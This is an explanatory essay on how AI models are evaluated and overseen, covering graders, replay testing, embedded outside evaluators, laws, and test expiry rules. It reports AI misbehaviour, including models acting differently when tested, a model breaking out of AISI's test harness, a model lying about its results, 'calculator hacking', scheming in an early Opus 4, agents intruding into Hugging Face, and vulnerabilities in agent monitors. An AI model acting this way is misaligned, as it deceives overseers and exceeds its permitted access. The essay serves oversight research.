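In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because it behaves well and never mentions one.

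Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized emissions tests, so investigators could look for it and the company could replace it. A language model could come to behave differently in tests without any engineer instructing it to. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for doing well on test-like tasks, and a model may learn from this to work out what the graders want. There would be no line of code to delete, and perhaps nobody who intended the result. A model trained not to mention tests might still recognize them without showing visible signs.

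Nitrogen oxides are also much easier to measure than misbehavior. An instrument in the trunk of a car can detect them, but whether a chatbot deceived its user is a matter of judgment. When there are many conversations to check, another AI model usually makes that judgment.

### Grading the answers

Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17% used AI models as judges at least some of the time, and 13% used human ratings. AI judges can agree well with people on everyday questions. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people did. Models did worse on METR's philosophical arguments, which suggests that they are less reliable when the judgment is harder.

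A high rate of agreement is also less reassuring when the misbehavior is rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 conversations contain serious deception. A grader catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100. Its labels match the truth 99.9% of the time, yet it flags 109 conversations, about 11 times the true number of deceptive ones. A grader that flagged nothing would match the truth 99.99% of the time.

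Evaluators have to measure missed cases and false alarms separately. AISI did this for an AI monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums. In one case of cheating, a model was given a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to break into the testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

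Human graders make mistakes too. When peralice skimmed the records that AI graders had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the graders seemed to have bugs. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had lied about its solutions by reporting slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Changing the graders to match the first impression would have made them worse.

People also change their criteria as they read more answers. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in 2024, after studying nine practitioners as they graded language model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out some of those criteria only by grading.

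OpenAI had a similar experience with "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Graders can't count a kind of misbehavior that nobody has thought of, so earlier results may look cleaner than they should. Adding a category improves the criterion, but new scores are then hard to compare with old ones unless someone regrades the old answers. Williams and colleagues deal with this by updating their list of misbehaviors and then finalizing the graders' instructions before they make any forecasts.

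### A road test for language models

The main proposal is to test a new model on real conversations. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and AI graders count how many of the replies contain each kind of misbehavior. These counts are used to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI can then check the forecast by applying the same graders to real use. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

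The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7.

The method predicted exact rates less well. The team had planned to show that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but the results did not support this. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. The team traced most of its largest errors to technical differences between the replays and real use, which it may be able to fix.

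Even an accurate forecast would not prove that the graders were right. If they miss half of all deception, they will miss the same share before and after release, and the forecast will still look perfect. The graders were themselves OpenAI models. They rely partly on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they may get worse as that reasoning becomes less revealing.

Agents that use software tools are harder to replay because their actions can change files or send messages. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. So the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original records and code, an AI judge trying to pick out the real version was right only about half the time.

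Replaying old conversations is least useful for detecting the rarest disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also leave out tasks that people will give only to a more capable model. Developers still need artificial tests for these dangers, although models recognize such tests easily.

Outsiders can replay conversations too, but with worse data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate version of this test needs conversations that only the developer has, whereas West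 Virginia University's engineers could test a Volkswagen on the road without the company's help.

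## What outside evaluators of AI companies achieve

The most accurate version of OpenAI's replay test needs conversations that only OpenAI has, so outsiders can run it only if the company lets them. Third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims, need the developer's permission for much of their work. They usually get access through an agreement with the company, and that agreement also determines what they may see and publish.

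### Testing, reviewing and judging the rule

Suppose an outside evaluator visits the company that releases a system after 20 trials without a failure. The evaluator could test the system by running more trials. It could review the company's argument and point out that 20 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Or it could judge the rule by asking how many failures would be acceptable and whether the trials resemble real use. An evaluator can do one of these jobs well without doing the other two.

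For years, outside work consisted largely of testing models shortly before release. METR (2025), for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it came out in November 2025. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, argues that such testing is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and too narrow, because the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says that testing finished models could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

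More recently, outside evaluators have begun reviewing companies' safety arguments. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a misaligned model that help cause a catastrophe. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the evidence and logic behind each claim. METR thought that Anthropic had not defined complex tasks clearly enough, and that the model might pursue bad goals "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning about them.

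Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to cause harm. METR disagreed, because such a model might mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

People whose job is to judge the criterion are harder to find. The nearest example is a six-week project at OpenAI by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine how well the company's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is a check of construct validity, which few outsiders have had the access to do. But the project is about the tests, and even a good test of deception doesn't establish how much deception is too much.

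OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names three other assessors. Apollo will look for attempts by models to subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the three is assigned to judge whether OpenAI's thresholds are set correctly.

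Evaluators sometimes criticize a company's criterion. In May, METR (2026) criticized the rule behind Anthropic's argument, objecting that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. METR can also judge the danger for itself, without relying on a company's criterion. Since late 2025 it has planned regular assessments of each company as a whole, which it intends to combine into a picture of the entire industry.

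### Who pays and who can edit

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment of research speed, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and METR used most of them to analyze data. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

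These evaluators depend on the companies more for access than for money, so even one that refuses a fee can have a reason to soften its criticism. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on trial risk assessments and given it access and tokens that it uses in its research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in November that criticizing a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

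Companies' rights over the text of outside reviews have varied a lot, even within a few weeks. On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. According to the review, Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of them to the conclusions.

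METR's November 5 assessment had better terms but a less transparent result. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rivals move faster.

The difference probably comes more from the subject than from the contract. The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half METR employees spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on computing power, staffing and AI use, so they had far more to reveal. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress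 and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could study. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, but it told readers that the check had been planned.

Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

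| Review | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Unreleased models, training records, approved staff | Request redactions of confidential information | Two reports planned |
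| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Some models and internal tests | Request redactions; no results on internal-only models | One report planned |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because these may be the most capable models a company has. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company. Transluce can also bring the committee any disputes about access.

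### How close is "employee-like"?

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

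The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

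OpenAI's program is more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots."

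If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule might well keep a worried engineer silent. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA faced comparable obstacles, and their doubts about MCAS did not reach the officials who could have acted on them.

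OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet the September promise.

### What happens to the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides the broadest evidence on whether companies act on outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at this Harvard research center collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

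The team then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings. A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under AI companies' own published frameworks. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the team had defined in advance.

For each significant finding, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%). It found that policymakers had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of these cases involved binding action.

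The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention to it. It may announce the fix without crediting the evaluator, or may already have known about the problem. If companies had acted on half of the 179 findings but publicly credited an outside evaluator in only 25 cases, the study would have produced the same result. From the public record alone, the true share of findings that led to action could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

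Some successes may also be missing from the count. If an evaluator shares a draft and the company fixes the problem before publication, the finding may never appear in a report. And companies had only a few months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

Other features of the study could make companies look better than they are. A documented fix may not work. The team also used companies' safety frameworks to decide what could be a hazard, so a danger that all the frameworks overlook would not count as an adverse finding. This was a fair way to hold companies to their own standards, but it can't show whether those standards cover the right hazards.

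Even on the most charitable interpretation, outsiders can't tell whether companies fix most of the significant problems that evaluators report, because a company that quietly fixes everything looks the same to the public as one that fixes very little. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, like those in industries such as transportation and finance.

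### What outside review has changed

Outside evaluators' clearest documented effects are on companies' written arguments. METR's draft review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Its final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR said Anthropic had addressed many of its earlier points before publishing the report.

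METR also judged Anthropic's redactions and found them reasonable on balance. It had asked for a summary of the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then told readers that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4, but it did not disclose the estimate itself.

The pattern continued in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, then a revised version from March, and expected the public report to change accordingly. METR again expected revisions after reviewing the research automation argument in May. It published reviews of both the original argument and the anticipated changes, but advised readers to use the review of the original. That was sensible, because the original shows what Anthropic considered sufficient before anyone outside the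 company objected.

Evaluators have also found faults in safeguards, which matters because a better-written report doesn't make a model safer by itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another assessment of its monitoring, which could be a chance to check the patches.

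Government testers have had similar successes. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI identified the flaws, who found them and the remedy, so outsiders could connect the fix to the finding.

There is less evidence that outside evaluators have changed a release. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version, saying it had fixed the underlying problem. But Anthropic was still training the model and had noticed some of the same behavior itself, so it might have made the changes without Apollo.

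METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments have mostly come too late to affect a release. Its October 2025 review drew on how people were already using Opus 4, and its May 2026 review relied partly on evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out. Such reviews can still improve the next report.

Outside review can also inform the public. Readers learned only through METR that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speedup was just below the threshold of two. NPR reports that METR's assessment raised concern among researchers and prompted calls for new regulation.

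### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The point about staffing has some force, since even the understaffed FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers. But authority alone isn't enough. JPMorgan's supervisor had plenty of it and did not follow up when the bank reported the new model that halved its measured risk.

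Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Accounting rules would generally treat auditors as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under that standard.

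METR disclosed another conflict of interest in November. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also wants them to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong. Few people have that expertise, and many of them work at AI companies or know people who do. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for a similar reason.

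METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it drew attention to the scale of the redactions. However, in the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Those conclusions may all have been correct, but outsiders don't yet know whether METR would call a major model too dangerous, or what Anthropic would do if it did. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the process.

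### Too early for audits

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether evaluators can "verify" or "audit" much at this stage. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted method for checking it. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but the models may have learned in training to game those benchmarks.

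She writes in a personal capacity, but her view matches OpenAI's remark about missing standards and is consistent with the weaknesses of existing safety tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If they are right, an evaluator with full access and independence could still be unable to certify that a model is safe.

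Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and scientists with no stake in moving quickly could help develop standards. Publication would also let others evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. She considers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack a good example, though METR did not publish the prompts or code it used.

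METR's assessment of Anthropic in November fell well short of this ideal because readers could not check its main conclusion. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss. Details of how AI speeds up research could help other companies speed up theirs, which is the danger the assessment was about.

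## Independent review of criteria: laws, proposals and limits

A law can require an AI company to admit outside evaluators, but those evaluators may still check only whether the company followed its own rules. In December 2026, three US states had laws on frontier AI and the European Union had a code of practice. None of these assigned an outsider to decide whether a company's thresholds were set at the right level.

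### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds, but the company chooses them. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders may learn the reasons only after the change. The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outside assessors. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according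 to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

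SB 53 provides for review of its own definitions but not for a similar review of the companies' thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's technology department recommends updates to the definitions, which the legislature can then adopt. Lawmakers evidently expected their definition of a frontier model to go out of date.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), makes a reasonable case for this approach. It argues that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that acting too early could lock in bad rules. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices while the government collects evidence and verifies their claims. Thresholds written into law in 2025 might well have been wrong by 2026. But if the government only verifies claims, companies still decide what counts as safe enough.

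New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). ARI had praised an earlier version for requiring reasonable safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version requires the same frameworks as California's law. But the New York law also creates an office with broad power to write rules, including new reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require a company that redefines a threshold to publish its results under both the old and new definitions. Outsiders lacked that comparison when Anthropic revised its research threshold in July.

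In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements.

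These are good rules for auditing compliance, but the audit covers nothing else. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards only for a model that can design, make and release a new virus with no human help. Its next model can't do that, but it can guide an amateur through every step. The company has described its threshold, tested the model and followed its framework. The auditor should report that the company complied with the law, and the law doesn't require the auditor to comment on the threshold.

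The European Union comes closest to requiring review of the criteria. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 4, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to proceed. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the company must set these criteria in advance and make them measurable. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the company must do a new assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is concern that its framework is inadequate. The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market.

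Assessing whether a framework is adequate could lead to a better threshold, but the company does the assessment itself. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

| Scheme | Who sets the thresholds | Outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | Company describes its approach | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | The company | Company describes its approach | Takes effect in January 2027 |
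| Illinois | The company | Yearly audit of compliance | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code | The company, in measurable terms | Independent evaluators in some cases | Voluntary; the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |

Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine in Illinois and New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

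### Moving the decision outside the company

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The firms pay for FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it and must approve most of its rule changes, usually after inviting public comment.

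AI companies can usually change their frameworks on the day they announce the change. Government approval and public comment would address this weakness. An AI body that copied FINRA's industry funding without these checks would be more like the committee that wrote the oil industry's safety indicators. All three unions withdrew from that committee.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing alone won't change companies' behavior. She also wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed safety checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities.

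Another proposal would have governments license private organizations to verify AI companies' safety. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes one version. The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulator would choose the metrics, and the government could withdraw its license if those metrics failed to deliver the outcomes. License renewal would then serve as a review of the criteria, provided the government could tell whether the metrics worked.

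Today's commercial evaluators are far from providing independent review of criteria. Many test customer-service agents and other business products, and they have few standards to apply. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says in every project she is "co-working to help define good." Clients need this help, but an evaluator who helped write a criterion is badly placed to criticize it later.

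In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
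3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. Legislation moderates the pace of AI progress across the industry.

The second principle would do the most to change who judges the criterion, because the government would decide what risk is unacceptable. The speed limit might include Amodei's proposed waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities". Somebody would have to define "significantly", and Anthropic's five attempts to define a threshold for AI research suggest this will be hard.

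Amodei had earlier proposed the FAA as a model for AI regulation. The FAA had the power to block the 737 MAX, but its own guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would respond within seconds. An AI agency with the same power would also need a duty to re-examine its guidance.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. The November principles partly address his objection, since they include the power to block models and they reject self-regulation as a complete solution, but they are only proposals. OpenAI supports a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require embedded evaluators. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a policy scholar told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration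 to veto AI regulation.

### How safe is safe enough?

Most of these schemes let developers or technical experts decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society should decide this through its democratic institutions. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In his view, technical experts in a democracy estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and elected representatives and regulators then decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

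For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of 1 death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the risks of everyday life. His design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. In a country of 340 million people, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target 3.4.

If an AI disaster would kill one person in every 100, each person's risk of dying in it is a hundredth of the chance that it happens. Starr's limit would then permit a 1% chance each year of a disaster that killed 3.4 million people, while his target would permit a one-in-a-million chance. Many people who accept the risk of driving would reject a 1% risk of losing millions of lives at once. Risk analysts therefore distinguish individual risk from societal risk, the chance of a single event with many deaths. Engineers can calculate both risks, but not how much of either the public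 should accept.

US state laws define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators have therefore already decided how severe an outcome must be, but they left companies to decide what probability of one is acceptable.

The nuclear precedent also shows how slow public decisions can be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt safety goals until 1986, almost 30 years after the first large American nuclear power plant opened and seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Even then, appointed commissioners made the decision. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on how often AI models cause disasters, so a company could claim to meet almost any numerical limit.

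Khlaaf and Myers West are right that technical expertise doesn't entitle developers to decide how much danger other people should accept. Even without a precise probability of harm, a legislature could decide which harms matter most and require a company to show that a model is safe, instead of requiring regulators to show that it is dangerous. Experts could then choose the tests.

### Noticing that a test has stopped working

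Even a publicly chosen criterion can become outdated. In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues recommend three main mechanisms for dealing with this.

The first is a standing review of whether metrics still track what they stand for. Gasser and colleagues envision a body whose main job is to evaluate evaluations. It would look for four warning signs:

- scores suddenly reach the top of the scale;
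- the best models' scores bunch together;
- scores improve but real-world results do not;
- test questions turn up in training data, as happened with several benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The reviewers would then ask what the failure reveals about the whole testing system, instead of just ordering a harder test. The third sign is the most valuable because it compares the metric with what people care about, but it is also the hardest to see. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still underdeveloped.

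The second mechanism is to use several evaluators with different incentives, so that a company or regulator can't easily capture them all. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of the flaws in safety tests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.3³ = 2.7% of flaws. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from an assumption that all three share, all three will miss about 15%. Three groups whose members trained at the same companies and use the same benchmarks may therefore catch few more flaws than one group would.

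Finally, every major set of tests would have an expiry date, after which results would count only if someone had shown that the tests still worked.

Gasser and colleagues cite US rules for AI medical devices as a sign that this approach is practical. These rules let a manufacturer set out in advance how it will change a device and validate each change. But this is a weak precedent, because the plan is mainly for changing the device, not for questioning the validation method. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that existing institutions can't yet do what they recommend, and they leave other researchers to work out which bodies should do it.

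### An expiry rule, worked through

Suppose a company wants to know whether its models can find dangerous flaws in software. It gives them programs with 100 planted flaws. A model that finds 50 or more needs strong safeguards. The company chose 50 because models below that score found no more than one in eight of the flaws in a sample of real software. A regulator then adds an expiry rule:

1. The test expires after six months, or sooner if a model scores above 90 or the answers leak.
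2. To renew it, an outside group takes a new model that scored below 50 and tries it on real software, using flaws that experts have found but not published.
3. The group must show with 95% confidence that the model finds fewer than one in eight.
4. If nobody renews the test, a low score no longer exempts a model from the safeguards.

Six months later, a new model scores 45. The outside group tries the model on 40 real flaws, and it finds 8, or one in five. A model that could find exactly one in eight would do at least this well about 12% of the time by luck. The company could therefore call the evidence against its test inconclusive and, without the expiry rule, keep using the test. Because the rule requires more than inconclusive evidence to keep a test, this one expires, and the model needs strong safeguards until someone has a test that works.

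The rule depends mostly on its last step. Companies would gladly let inconvenient tests lapse if the safeguards expired with them. If the old test stayed in use until a new one was ready, the expiry date would have as little effect as the launch constraint that NASA waived for six flights in a row.

The rule can also scrap good tests. With only 40 real flaws, the model can find at most one for the group to reach 95% confidence. Suppose the test is sound and the model's true rate is one in sixteen, half the limit. The model would find one flaw or none only 28% of the time, so the test would usually expire. With 400 flaws, the model could find up to 38, and the test would expire less than 1% of the time. But experts would have to find ten times as many flaws and keep them secret.

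The expiry period should depend on how fast AI is improving. Suppose models' abilities double every four months by some measure, and a test becomes useless once models are four times as capable as when the company adopted it. The test will then last eight months. All four legal schemes call for a review of the framework at least once a year, so a company that did the minimum could use the test for four months too long.

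### Inspecting the auditors

Someone also has to check the people who renew the tests. Financial auditing faced this problem long before AI did. Until 2002, the main check on large US accounting firms was review by one another. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The next month, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte, had reviewed Andersen and given it a clean report. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit public companies.

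The board's inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits. They record a serious deficiency when an auditor has approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. They found such deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, the rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

These figures show that independent inspectors often find problems in audits that an accounting firm has already approved. An auditor can collect too little evidence about accounts that happen to be correct, so the 39% is not the share of companies that published false accounts.

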